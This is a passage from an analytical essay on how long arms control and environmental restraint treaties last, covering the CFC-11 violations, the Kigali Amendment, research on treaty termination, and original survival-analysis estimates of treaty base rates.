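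Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and an international team answered that a year later. They used stations on islands in South Korea and Japan, which often lie downwind of China, and ran weather models backwards to find where polluted air had come from. They estimated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That increase was 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The stations could not detect emissions from western China or many other parts of the world, so the rest remains unexplained. Production must have been much larger than the emissions, because most of the gas stays in the foam for years.

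China inspected more than a thousand companies, closed illegal plants and tightened its control of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material. It said the illegal production it had found was far too small to explain the scientists' estimates. In February 2021 two papers in *Nature* reported that global CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000, and that eastern China's had returned to their pre-2013 level. The episode will probably delay ozone recovery by about a year, though nobody knows how much illegal CFC-11 is still inside buildings and refrigerators.

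The parties never formally found China in breach, although the Multilateral Fund had agreed to pay it $150 million to close its CFC factories. Pressure and publicity seem to have been enough to stop the violations. It probably helped that the violators were private companies breaking Chinese law, so the government could stop them without admitting that it had broken its own promise. A government that wanted the gas for itself would have been harder to persuade.

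The violation still lasted about six years before anyone reported it. Other countries took much longer to learn the extent of the Soviet germ weapons programme. Detecting the CFC-11 emissions required no defector, because the gas mixes into air that any country can sample. But monitoring is patchy, and IISD notes that the November 2025 meeting adopted a decision on improving regional monitoring. KT Press reports a similar unexplained gap between declared and measured emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants.

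### The Kigali Amendment

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete ozone but can warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and added HFCs to the protocol. Industrialized countries must cut their use by 85 percent by 2036. China and most other developing countries have until 2045 to cut theirs by 80 percent, and India and some other hot countries have until 2047 to reach 85 percent. Full compliance could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

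The amendment took effect in 2019, and 176 of the protocol's 198 parties have ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Those that have not include Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Ukraine. They have lost little so far by staying out, because the ban on trading HFCs with non-parties does not begin until 2033.

Early results are good. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets. But these targets were the easiest, and demand for air conditioning is growing quickly in developing countries.

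The United States ratified the amendment in 2022, when the Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27. American chemical companies had patented replacements for HFCs and lobbied for the amendment. President Trump had already signed a law in December 2020 that required the same 85 percent cut. In his second term he left the Paris Agreement again and in January 2026 ordered withdrawal from the UN's climate convention, but he has not withdrawn from the Montreal Protocol. His Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 2025 to let some supermarkets, cold stores and other users buy HFC equipment for longer. The proposal left the national limit on HFC supply in place, and changing the cuts the law requires would take an act of Congress.

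Funding may be a bigger problem than membership. Before the parties met in Kigali again in November 2026, their expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.692 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, according to an earlier allAfrica report. The EIA had recommended roughly matching the record $965 million of the previous three years. The parties agreed on $695 million, but only $360 million of that is new money and the rest is carried over. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) also reports the $695 million total.

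That is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate. The $335 million carried over suggests that a lack of money has not been the only thing slowing projects. But if Barrett is right that payments made the treaty worth joining for poorer countries, a lasting shortfall would weaken one of the treaty's two main supports just as those countries' HFC limits begin to tighten.

### Whether cheap substitutes made it easy

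Sceptics say that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it required so little. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and a small number of companies made most of the world's supply. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites EPA calculations from the 1980s that put the cost of the cuts to the United States at about $21 billion and the benefits at more than $3.5 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if the United States had acted alone. If these figures are roughly right, the United States, the most important country, didn't face the temptation to stay out that Barrett's theory assumes.

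Defenders reply that substitutes looked cheap only afterwards. In 1987 nobody was selling a good replacement for CFCs in car air conditioners or for cleaning many kinds of electronics. DuPont had known of promising chemicals for years but saw no market for them while CFCs were legal and cheap. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argues in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the treaty created this market by making it certain that CFC sales would fall. Within months, competing producers agreed to share the cost of toxicity tests on the leading candidates. The telephone company AT&T announced in January 1988 that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent made partly from orange peel, and other electronics firms soon found ways to avoid cleaning them.

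The defenders are largely right about timing. A guaranteed market made companies finish developing substitutes that chemists already had good reason to think possible. But it could not have helped much if no such chemicals existed, as the protocol's exemptions show. When industrialized countries had to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no adequate replacement, and the parties let the United States keep using more than a third of its 1991 amount that year. Industrialized countries stopped making new halons for most purposes more than thirty years ago, but aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires because nothing else works well enough, according to IISD's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

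## What studies of many treaties show about which ones last

The histories of the six treaties suggest several reasons why restraint lasts. The parties may not want what they have given up, may have a cheap substitute, or may be unable to detect cheating. Six cases cannot show which reason matters most. Studies of hundreds or thousands of agreements have a better chance of showing this, but most of those agreements have little in common with a weapons ban. The most relevant study is a master's thesis on how long arms control agreements last, but a flaw undermines its main results.

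### How often international agreements end

Helfer (2005) points out in *Exiting Treaties* that until the mid-2000s scholars largely ignored how states leave treaties. He found that only about 3.5 percent of multilateral agreements had even one member withdraw. This count is of little use for understanding restraint treaties because it leaves out two-party treaties such as the ABM and INF treaties, agreements that expired, as New START did, and agreements that members ignored without leaving.

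One reason states seldom withdraw from treaties may be that other states cooperate less with them afterward. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt tested this idea with a dataset of all the treaties on the UN's register, and he argues that when a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members ratify fewer new agreements with it. The American exit from the ABM Treaty doesn't fit this pattern well, since Russia signed the Moscow Treaty with the United States before the notice period had ended. But few countries can easily avoid dealing with the United States, so a smaller state would probably lose more cooperation by leaving a treaty.

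In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko followed 7,966 agreements of every kind, including those between two countries, that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. He treated an agreement as ended once it dropped off the State Department's yearly list of agreements in force.

About a fifth of the American agreements had ended by the time the data stopped, after an average of 7.3 years. That average understates how long American agreements last because it leaves out the four-fifths that were still in force. Counting both groups, the average agreement had been in force for 15.3 years, and even that figure is too low, since many of the surviving agreements will continue for decades. Statisticians call an agreement that is still in force right-censored, meaning that its full lifespan is unknown but at least as long as its present age.

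Nyarko used survival analysis to account for agreements that were still in force when the data stopped. Medical researchers use the same method when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It estimates a hazard rate, the chance per year that an agreement still in force will end. An agreement that is seven years old when the data stop contributes seven years of survival to the estimate and then drops out, so the researcher doesn't have to classify it as a success or a failure.

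Nyarko's main question was whether the legal form of an agreement affects how long it lasts. A US president can submit an agreement to the Senate as a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote, or conclude it as an executive agreement, which usually rests on an ordinary law. Only 5 percent of the agreements he studied were treaties. His estimates imply that a typical agreement had about a 14 percent chance of ending during the study period if it was a treaty, and about a 40 percent chance if it was an executive agreement. The difference remained after he allowed for the subject, the partner country and the president who signed.

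Nyarko thinks presidents make the effort to win over the Senate only for promises they mean to keep, so other governments can take the choice of a treaty as a sign that the promise is serious. The gap was slightly wider for agreements signed when the president had weak support in the Senate, which fits his explanation, but he calls that evidence preliminary. If he is right, Senate approval is mainly a sign of commitment, and putting a doubtful promise into a treaty would not make it last. The Senate approved the Washington, ABM and INF treaties and New START, and all four have ended.

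These figures also come mostly from agreements on routine matters such as defence supplies, taxes and stolen vehicles. The data do not distinguish between agreements that the two governments replaced with better ones and agreements that the United States abandoned.

### What alliances show about different endings

*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) avoided this last problem by recording how each agreement ended. It followed 304 two-party military alliances, formed between 1816 and 1989, until the end of 2001. It counted an alliance again if its members had substantially rewritten it, so the sample contains slightly fewer than 304 distinct alliances.

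| What happened to the alliance | Number | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| The members replaced it with an agreement on different terms | 75 | 14.3 years |
| A member lost its independence | 33 | 11.2 years |
| A member violated or abandoned it | 105 | 8.8 years |
| It served its purpose or ended on schedule | 47 | 7.9 years |
| It was still in force, or continued under a near-identical successor | 44 | not calculated |

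Alliances that did what their members wanted lasted the shortest time, and those that ended in violation lasted about a year longer on average. Leeds and Savun conclude that duration is a poor measure of a commitment's reliability. The same caution applies to restraint treaties. The 1972 SALT agreement lasted its planned five years, while the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about seventeen years.

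Leeds and Savun then estimated what makes an alliance likely to end early, whether by violation or by renegotiation. They reasoned that governments sign only when they expect to benefit, so they expected alliances to end early when circumstances had changed since signing. A shift of more than 10 percent in either member's share of world power raised the risk of an early end at any given time by 88 percent, and a change in either member's political institutions raised it by 53 percent. A large fall in the threat from other countries raised it by 62 percent, though this result depends on the cutoff they chose for a large fall. The risk more than tripled if a member formed an alliance with another country. Leeds and Savun suspect that some of those governments looked for a new ally because they had already decided to drop the old one.

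The terms of the alliance mattered too. Violation was 62 percent less likely if the agreement also covered nonmilitary cooperation. Alliances that specified how long they would last, or how they could end, were over two and a half times as likely to end in renegotiation. This supports the view that a fixed term often leads the parties to negotiate an update, as happened when START I was running out in 2009.

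However, an alliance is a promise to help a partner, while most restraint treaties bind rivals, so some of the findings may apply in reverse. When outside threats decline, allies have less reason to stay together, but rivals who feel safer may find it easier to keep forgoing a weapon.

### Arms control agreements too young to count

In her master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (2021), Budlong asked which features of arms control agreements are associated with a long life. She started with the political scientist Sarah Kreps's dataset of 48 agreements proposed since 1945 and kept the 29 that had entered into force. She counted an agreement as long-lived if it had lasted more than 24 years.

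She recorded whether each agreement had a nuclear-armed member, a way to verify compliance, a body for settling disputes, and a provision for technology transfer. She then used qualitative comparative analysis, which compares a small number of cases to find the combinations of features that go with a given outcome. She found that long life was associated with having a nuclear-armed member, having a body for settling disputes and, more surprisingly, having no verification. It was also associated with having no provision for technology transfer, though only two agreements had one.

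The 24-year threshold is a problem because an agreement that took effect in 1997 or later could not have passed it by 2021, however well it was working. Of the 29 agreements, seven counted as short, all because they were too recent. These seven include the nuclear-weapon-free zone in South-East Asia, which took effect in 1997, and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

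In Budlong's analysis, agreements counted as short because they were recent, not because they had failed. She treated an agreement as still in force if a later one had replaced it, so even the SALT agreement that expired in 1977 counted as long. Because her analysis therefore compares older agreements with newer ones, any feature that became more or less common over time will seem to affect how long agreements last. For example, if negotiators had stopped creating bodies to handle disputes in 1996, every agreement without one would be recent, and those bodies would seem to make agreements last longer.

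The surprising result about verification disappears in a simple count. In the codings the thesis describes, nine of the twelve agreements with verification (75 percent) counted as long-lived, as did thirteen of the seventeen without it (76 percent). The result for nuclear-armed members is nearly as weak. Eighteen of the twenty-three agreements with a nuclear-armed member counted as long-lived, compared with four of the other six. If one more of those six had counted as long-lived, they would have had the higher share.

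Budlong acknowledges most of these problems. She writes that her method cannot show that a lack of verification makes agreements last, and she suggests that later researchers use a hazard model, as Nyarko did. Such a model would handle the young agreements properly, but the sample would still mix different kinds of agreement. It includes the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Zangger Committee, two groups of exporting countries that coordinate their controls on nuclear equipment. Both have lasted since the 1970s without verification. Their members agree to check what they sell, which most would want to do anyway, so their survival is weak evidence about whether states can give up a weapon without inspectors.

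Reddie (2019), in *Governing Insecurity*, studied whether states comply with arms control agreements, rather than how long the agreements last. He built his own dataset of how agreements are designed and compared them by type, depth of verification, whether they were permanent, and who belonged to them. Budlong reports that Reddie found no significant difference in compliance between two-party and larger agreements. Reddie also found a substantial risk of non-compliance both in agreements with no verification and in those with the most demanding kind, challenge inspections, which let a party demand access to a site it suspects.

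Both authors infer that a moderate amount of verification may be best. The evidence against having no inspections is stronger than the evidence against challenge inspections. Without inspections, many violations stay hidden, so the true violation rate is probably even higher than the recorded one. With challenge inspections, the recorded rate may be high partly because inspectors find breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed.

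### Why inspected agreements may look fragile

Measuring how verification affects a treaty's lifespan would be hard even with a large, well-coded dataset, because governments don't choose verification at random. They insist on inspectors when they distrust the other side and the weapon matters, and those agreements would be at risk with or without inspectors.

Comparing agreements that have inspections with those that don't can be badly misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that, without inspections, 1 in 100 agreements between friendly states and 8 in 100 between rivals would end each year, and that inspections halve the risk. If all the agreements between rivals have inspections and none of those between friendly states do, 4 in 100 inspected agreements end each year, compared with 1 in 100 uninspected ones. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that inspections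 make an agreement four times as likely to end, when they actually halve the risk.

The bias can also work in the opposite direction and make inspections look more effective than they are. According to New Books Network's summary (2026), Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that political upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader, can make arms control between enemies possible. Gorbachev's rise, for example, led to both Soviet acceptance of foreign inspectors and better relations with the United States, so a treaty from those years may have lasted because of the inspectors, the better relations or both.

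Leeds and Savun found a similar puzzle in alliances. Members that promised close military coordination in peacetime were more likely to violate their agreement, and Leeds and Savun had no clear explanation. They note that governments may ask for such coordination because they expect trouble, and that the study's design cannot separate the effect of that expectation from the effect of the promise.

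A better comparison would follow one treaty before and after its verification changed. The INF Treaty comes close, since Russia's first known violations occurred some years after inspections ended. That timing is consistent with inspections deterring cheating, but Russia's relations with the West were also worsening in those years.

Inspections also produce evidence of breaches, and a government must then decide whether to act on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. It says this may prolong an agreement but weaken American security. The United States waited a long time to leave the INF Treaty, which fits this argument, although it also had practical reasons to wait. If the institute is even partly right, some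 treaties in these datasets lasted a long time because governments tolerated violations, and a researcher who counts them as successes will draw the wrong conclusions about which designs work.

The terms of an agreement are another source of selection. In a 1996 article, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most treaties because most treaties ask for little more than the parties would have done anyway. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, found something similar among 29 European agreements on non-nuclear forces since 1918. Only seven changed the military balance, while the rest preserved an existing balance or front line.

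An agreement that records the present balance can still be useful because it stops either side from trying to change it. But its long life is weaker evidence that states can hold back from something they want. The same doubt applies to the ABM Treaty's first decade and the Antarctic mining ban, and such agreements seem to be common, judging by Lippert's figures.

### Fewer new inspection systems since the 1990s

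Governments have created few new inspection systems lately. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups by how the parties check compliance. The largest group, nearly 40 percent of the agreements, had no oversight at all. In the other three, parties could raise concerns with one another, reported on themselves, or had inspectors or some other way to verify what each state was doing.

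Wan and colleagues counted seventeen new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, has since expired. They conclude that states accept inspection only when they have some trust in each other and much to lose from undetected cheating.

These figures come from a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026, in which about sixty students and professionals worked with the university's database of agreements. They are best treated as preliminary. The article defines its top category as agreements with an independent inspecting body, but it includes the INF Treaty, under which the two governments inspected each other. It also claims in a heading that 40 percent of regulated weapons have no oversight, which doesn't follow from a count of agreements, because several agreements can cover the same weapon.

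The broad pattern is probably right, since errors in a few cases would not explain a drop from seventeen to none. Even without a loss of trust, some decline was to be expected once treaties covered the weapons that were easiest to inspect. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has its own inspectors and is still in force, so negotiators had no need to write another treaty of that kind ten years later.

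The count also shows only when governments created agreements, not how long the agreements lasted. The article calls some verification systems the most durable but gives no lifespans to support this.

### Why arms control is rare

States seldom agree to limit their arms, even though an agreement could save both sides money they would spend on an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the monitoring an agreement requires. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but the same information may help a rival attack it. For example, an inspector who counts missiles also learns where they are. The Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, adds that monitoring can expose weapons the agreement doesn't cover.

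An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring satisfies one side without endangering the other. If the least monitoring the first side will accept is more than the second can safely allow, they will go on arming, even though both would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman make this argument using a formal model in which only one state can arm, and they show in an appendix that the main results hold if both can.

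The theory fits much of the record of the six treaties. Governments reached agreements on battleships and missile silos, which outsiders could count from a distance without learning much else. The INF Treaty restricted inspectors to listed sites and factory gates, which limited what else they could learn. In 2001, the United States objected that inspections under the biological weapons protocol would reveal too little about cheats and too much about defensive research, which implied that no level of monitoring was acceptable.

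But governments had already signed the Biological Weapons Convention without any inspections. The theory can explain why the convention was so easy to violate, but not why states concluded it. To explain that, one has to add that the United States had already given up biological weapons and thought it had little to lose.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, apply the same reasoning to technologies with both civilian and military uses. Nearly every technology has both to some degree, so dual use alone cannot explain why states manage to control some weapons and not others. They argue that it also matters how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and each inspection exposes more that is unrelated to the agreement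 when the technology is deeply embedded, so cooperation is hardest when both are true.

Biological research meets both conditions, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Battleships meet neither, since they have no commercial use. Governments were able to control CFCs even though they had civilian uses everywhere. The Montreal Protocol limits production and trade for every ordinary purpose, so officials seldom need to know what a buyer wants the gas for. Negotiators can sometimes avoid the problem of telling uses apart by setting limits that apply whatever the purpose.

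Monitoring only becomes the obstacle if both sides want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that often they don't. Each side gains from cooperation but also wants the best terms for itself, so it may prefer to wait for a stronger position. This explains the lack of a successor to New START better than difficulties with monitoring do. The United States and Russia had worked out inspections that both could accept, and their recent disagreements have been over whether China, France and Britain must take part.

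*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, has a broader scope than the datasets described so far, which mostly contain modern agreements that governments at least signed or announced. It lists attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity onwards, including medieval bans on the crossbow and the 1899 declaration against expanding bullets. Scharre and Lamberth argue that success depends first on whether states want a ban, given how horrible the weapon seems and how useful it is, and then on whether the ban is workable. They say a workable ban needs a clear rule about what is prohibited, a way to tell who has broken it, and a small enough number of states that must agree.

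Their list is valuable because it includes many failures, but it works better as a set of examples than as a statistical sample. Most of the early entries are rules about what armies may use in battle. Such a rule can hold because each side fears retaliation in kind, but that fear doesn't stop either side from building the weapon.

Restraint may also be more common than lists of agreements suggest, because a weapon that a government considered but never built leaves few traces and gets less attention than a broken treaty. By one estimate, states have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and they abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all lost interest in weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Historians also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology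 could never have worked, so they don't count it as a case of restraint.

Some legal scholars conclude that people are too pessimistic about restraint. That is probably true of restraint in general, but it is less clear for restraint by agreement. In many of the known cases, a single government cut a programme because it was expensive or officials were fighting over the budget, and other countries remained free to continue. The records probably also leave out some failures, since the Soviet germ weapons programme nearly stayed secret.

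### Why agreements end

A theory of why agreements are rare doesn't explain why existing ones end, because by the time a treaty enters into force, its parties have found terms and monitoring they can accept, or have decided to do without monitoring. Something has to change before one of them wants to leave, as Leeds and Savun assumed in their study of alliances.

The danger of transparency may prevent many agreements, but it had little to do with how the strong treaties ended. The Washington and ABM treaties ended without any dispute over inspections, and the INF Treaty broke down over a missile that appeared after inspections had stopped. New START comes closest to being an exception, because Russia refused to readmit American inspectors during the war in Ukraine. The inspectors could have gathered much the same information as before, but Russia had more reason to fear how the United States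 would use it. The treaty still remained in force until its term ran out.

Changes in power and domestic politics explain the endings better. Japanese officers who rejected the naval ratios gained control of policy in the 1930s. The Soviet collapse left Russia too weak to answer an American missile defence, so the United States risked less by leaving the ABM Treaty. Both cases fit what Leeds and Savun found for alliances, but their threshold for a change in power is low. Over thirty years, most countries' share of world power will change by more than 10 percent, whether or not their treaties survive. The Soviet collapse was among the largest such changes of the century, yet it did no visible harm to the Antarctic Treaty or the Montreal Protocol.

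Canfil points out in *System Shocks* that only some inventions that disrupt warfare also disrupt the agreements that cover them. A state that makes a breakthrough may give it up or hide it instead of challenging the rules, and its rivals may decide not to object. When there is a dispute, the stronger side doesn't always win.

The six treaties include examples of each outcome. Interceptors that could hit a warhead directly helped end the ABM Treaty. Aircraft carriers changed naval war at least as much, but the Washington treaty had capped them from the start and no country withdrew because of them. When genetic engineering made germ weapons more attractive, the Soviet government kept its work secret and stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention.

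Expectations about other members also matter. Kaplow (2014) observes that violations of an agreement rise and fall over time while its design stays the same, so design cannot fully explain them. He argues that whether a state complies often depends on whether it expects enough of the others to do so. This account fits the Soviet insiders who assumed that the Americans were still making germ weapons, but not the United States, which did not want the weapons and kept complying after it learned of the Soviet cheating.

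In most of these cases, a change in power, technology or trust ended a treaty only if it gave a party a new reason to want the forbidden weapon or less to lose by leaving. The arms control datasets cover neither factor. They record each agreement's terms and members, which researchers can look up decades later. A government's interest in a weapon it has promised not to build is much harder to trace, and officials have good reason not to record it.

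## Calculating a base rate from treaty lifespans

The most useful base rate for restraint treaties is a hazard rate, the chance that a treaty ends in a given year. The published datasets do not include one for these treaties, so the estimates below are original calculations from the treaties' dates.

### Why averaging the ended treaties misleads

Estimating how long restraint treaties last by averaging only those that have ended leaves out longer-lived treaties that are still in force. The Washington treaty was in force for 13.4 years, the ABM Treaty for 29.7 and the INF Treaty for 31.2, an average of 24.7 years. By 4 December 2026, the Montreal Protocol had been in force for 37.9 years, the Biological Weapons Convention for 51.7 and the Antarctic Treaty for 65.5.

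Another treaty's failure can also raise the average and make restraint look more durable. If the parties ended the Montreal Protocol tomorrow, the average life of the ended treaties would rise to 28.0 years. Averaging all six treaties, using present ages for the three still in force, gives 38.2 years. That is still too low because those three are right-censored, like most of the agreements in Nyarko's study, and their final lifespans will be longer.

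### The estimate with a constant hazard

The simplest estimate assumes that the hazard is the same every year and for every treaty. One treaty in force for one year counts as one treaty-year, and the hazard is the number of endings divided by the total number of treaty-years. The six treaties have had three endings in about 229 treaty-years:

hazard = 3 / 229 = 0.0131, or 1.3 percent a year

With a constant hazard h, the share of treaties still in force after t years is e^(−ht). Setting that share to one half gives the median life, the age by which half of the treaties have ended:

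median = ln 2 / h = 0.693 / 0.0131 = 53 years

The mean life is 1/h, or 76 years. It is higher than the median of 53 years because a few treaties would last a very long time, so researchers usually report the median. The median estimate is more than double the average life of the ended treaties, entirely because it includes the survivors' 155 treaty-years.

Three endings is a small sample, and chance could easily have produced one or six instead. If the true hazard were 0.27 percent a year, 229 treaty-years would produce 0.62 endings on average, and three or more would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. If the true hazard were 3.8 percent, there would be 8.8 endings on average, and three or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. These two hazards are the limits of an exact 95 percent confidence interval, which corresponds to median lifespans of 18 to 257 years.

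For comparison, *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, uses a study of 825 women with ovarian cancer, 550 of whom died before the study closed. We would need about thirty treaty endings to narrow the interval for treaties until its upper end was roughly twice its lower end.

### The Kaplan–Meier curve

The Kaplan–Meier method, which is standard in medicine, estimates the share of treaties that survive to each age without assuming a constant hazard. The estimate starts at 100 percent and falls at each age at which a treaty ended. If n treaties were still under observation just before that age and d of them ended then, the method multiplies the surviving share by (1 − d/n).

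At age 13.4 years, all six treaties were under observation and one ended, so the curve falls to 5/6, or 83 percent. At 29.7 years, one of the remaining five ended, so it falls to 5/6 × 4/5, or 67 percent. At 31.2 years, one of the remaining four ended, so it falls to 67 percent × 3/4, or 50 percent. No treaty in the group has ended at a greater age, so the curve stays at 50 percent.

The median life is usually read as the age at which the curve first reaches 50 percent, which here is 31 years. If the group had included one more surviving treaty of a similar age, the curve would have stopped at 57 percent and there would be no median.

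The flat part of the curve also does not mean that treaties become permanent after 31 years. After 51.7 years, only the Antarctic Treaty remains under observation. If it ended tomorrow, the curve would fall from 50 percent to zero. Clark and colleagues warn that the tail of such a curve is often too uncertain to interpret, and suggest that ending the graph earlier may be sensible.

The two medians of 31 and 53 years are consistent with each other, given so few cases. Under the constant hazard, 66 percent of treaties would still be in force after 31.2 years, and three of these six were. Three out of six is compatible with a true share anywhere from 12 to 88 percent, by the same kind of exact calculation as before.

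### Changing which treaties count

The choice of reference class, the set of past cases from which a base rate is taken, matters more than the choice of formula. The constant-hazard median is 53 years for all six treaties, but leaving one out can change it to as little as 38 years (without the Antarctic Treaty) or as much as 75 (without the Washington treaty). Adding New START, which ended after exactly fifteen years, lowers the median to 42. Counting from signature instead of entry into force adds only about two years.

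Defining the class by subject changes the result far more. Six treaties between Washington and Moscow have limited deployed weapons: the SALT I interim agreement (5.0 years), the ABM Treaty (29.7), the INF Treaty (31.2), START I (15.0), SORT (7.7) and New START (15.0). The figures for START I and SORT are calculated from exact dates given by the Congressional Research Service. All six have ended, after about 104 treaty-years in total, so the hazard is 5.8 percent a year and the median lifespan is 12 years.

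A constant hazard rate fits this group poorly because four of the six treaties had end dates. New START, for example, was unlikely to end in its third year but certain to end in its fifteenth. The group's Kaplan–Meier median lifespan is 15 years, which mostly reflects the durations that negotiators wrote into the treaties.

### Changing what counts as an ending

Clark and colleagues advise researchers to state exactly which event they are timing. A study of deaths from ovarian cancer, for example, censors a patient who dies of something else at the date of her death, while a study of deaths from any cause counts her death. The same choice applies to treaties. If only withdrawals count as endings, and the four treaties that expired or were replaced are censored, the US–Russian group has two endings in 104 treaty-years. The hazard falls to 1.9 percent a year and the median rises to 36 years.

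That calculation is valid only if the censoring is uninformative, meaning that a treaty that dropped out of observation was as likely to fail as one that stayed in. This holds for treaties still in force when the count ends, but it is doubtful for treaties that expired. The parties could have extended START I for five years at a time, but according to the Congressional Research Service neither wanted to, partly because some of its provisions had begun to interfere with their military programmes. Counting every legal end, whatever the reason, avoids having to guess what would have happened next. Clark and colleagues similarly recommend counting death from any cause rather than death from a particular disease, because it is harder to misclassify.

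Readers who care more about the restraint than the text will want to count a successor treaty as a continuation. START I, SORT and New START then become one regime that lasted 31.2 years, and the US–Russian group has four endings in 97 treaty-years, which gives an annual hazard of 4.1 percent and a median lifespan of 17 years. Counting the whole strategic series since 1972 as one regime, despite the gap before START I, gives a single run of 53 years and raises the group's median to 26 years.

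Using effective instead of formal lifespans moves the estimate for the original six treaties in the other direction. The INF Treaty then lasted about twenty years, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no effective life because the Soviet Union was violating it from the first day. Leaving the other four lifespans unchanged, which overstates how long the Washington treaty's weight limits held, gives four endings in 166 treaty-years, an annual hazard of 2.4 percent and a median lifespan of 29 years. Counting the roughly thirty-four years since 1992 for the Biological Weapons Convention would raise the median to about 35.

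These effective lives are less certain than the formal ones. When an intelligence service discovers a secret breach, it often knows only that the breach began at some earlier date. Statisticians call this left-censoring, and the formulas used here do not account for it. They also count undiscovered breaches as compliance, so the true hazard for effective life is probably higher than 2.4 percent.

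### A wider list of treaties

A larger class reduces the influence of any single case. The Congressional Research Service's catalogue ends with a table of nineteen arms control and nonproliferation treaties, eighteen of which have entered into force. They include the Antarctic Treaty, the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the Outer Space Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. The table gives only years, so the lifespans are approximate. Treaties listed as in force in September 2025 are assumed to be in force still.

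Five of the eighteen treaties have ended, if a treaty counts as ended once the United States or Russia has left it. They are the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, New START, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over one another's territory to observe military activity. Five endings in about 703 treaty-years give an annual hazard of 0.7 percent and a median lifespan of 97 years. If the last two are not counted as ended, because they continued among their other members, the median rises to about 165 years.

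The Kaplan–Meier curve for this list never falls to 50 percent; its last drop, at 31 years, takes it to 63 percent. Censoring affects the result more here than it did with the six, because several treaties on this list are young. The treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, for example, entered into force in 2021, so it does not affect the estimate for later ages.

But the list leaves out SALT I, START I and SORT, which had all ended by the time the catalogue's current edition appeared. Leaving them out is reasonable for a table in the catalogue, since they are mainly of historical interest and are described at length elsewhere in it, but it seriously distorts an estimate of treaty lifespans. Including them gives eight endings in 731 treaty-years and lowers the estimated median lifespan from 97 years to 63.

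The table shows how the results depend on these choices. All the figures are original calculations.

| Treaties and method of counting | Endings | Treaty-years | Hazard per year | Median if hazard is constant (95% interval) | Kaplan–Meier median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six main treaties, formal life | 3 | 229 | 1.3% | 53 years (18–257) | 31 years |
| The six plus New START | 4 | 244 | 1.6% | 42 years (17–155) | 31 years |
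| The six, effective life | 4 | 166 | 2.4% | 29 years (11–106) | 20 years |
| Six US–Russian treaties, each separately | 6 | 104 | 5.8% | 12 years (5–33) | 15 years |
| The same, only withdrawals count as endings | 2 | 104 | 1.9% | 36 years (10–296) | 30 years |
| The same, START I to New START as one | 4 | 97 | 4.1% | 17 years (7–62) | 30 years |
| The same, SALT I to New START as one | 3 | 114 | 2.6% | 26 years (9–128) | 31 years |
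| Eighteen treaties in the catalogue's table | 5 | 703 | 0.7% | 97 years (42–300) | not reached |
| The eighteen plus SALT I, START I and SORT | 8 | 731 | 1.1% | 63 years (32–147) | not reached |

The highest hazard in the table is about eight times the lowest, even though both are calculated from accurate dates. A narrow class of similar treaties includes very few endings, and broadening it adds endings from treaties that have less in common. The list of eighteen, for instance, includes the Seabed Treaty, which bans states from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, something few governments seem to have wanted to do. Statistical tests cannot determine how similar treaties must be to belong in the same class.

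### Classes picked by their outcome

The first row is probably the least trustworthy, though it looks the most natural. Its six treaties are well-known cases chosen to illustrate different ways for restraint to end or endure, so three have ended and three have not. That choice fixed the number of endings in advance, and the Kaplan–Meier curve settles at 50 percent because half of the chosen treaties survived. Another writer could have picked four failures and two survivors with equal justification. The 95 percent interval does not reflect this, because it covers only chance within the chosen group.

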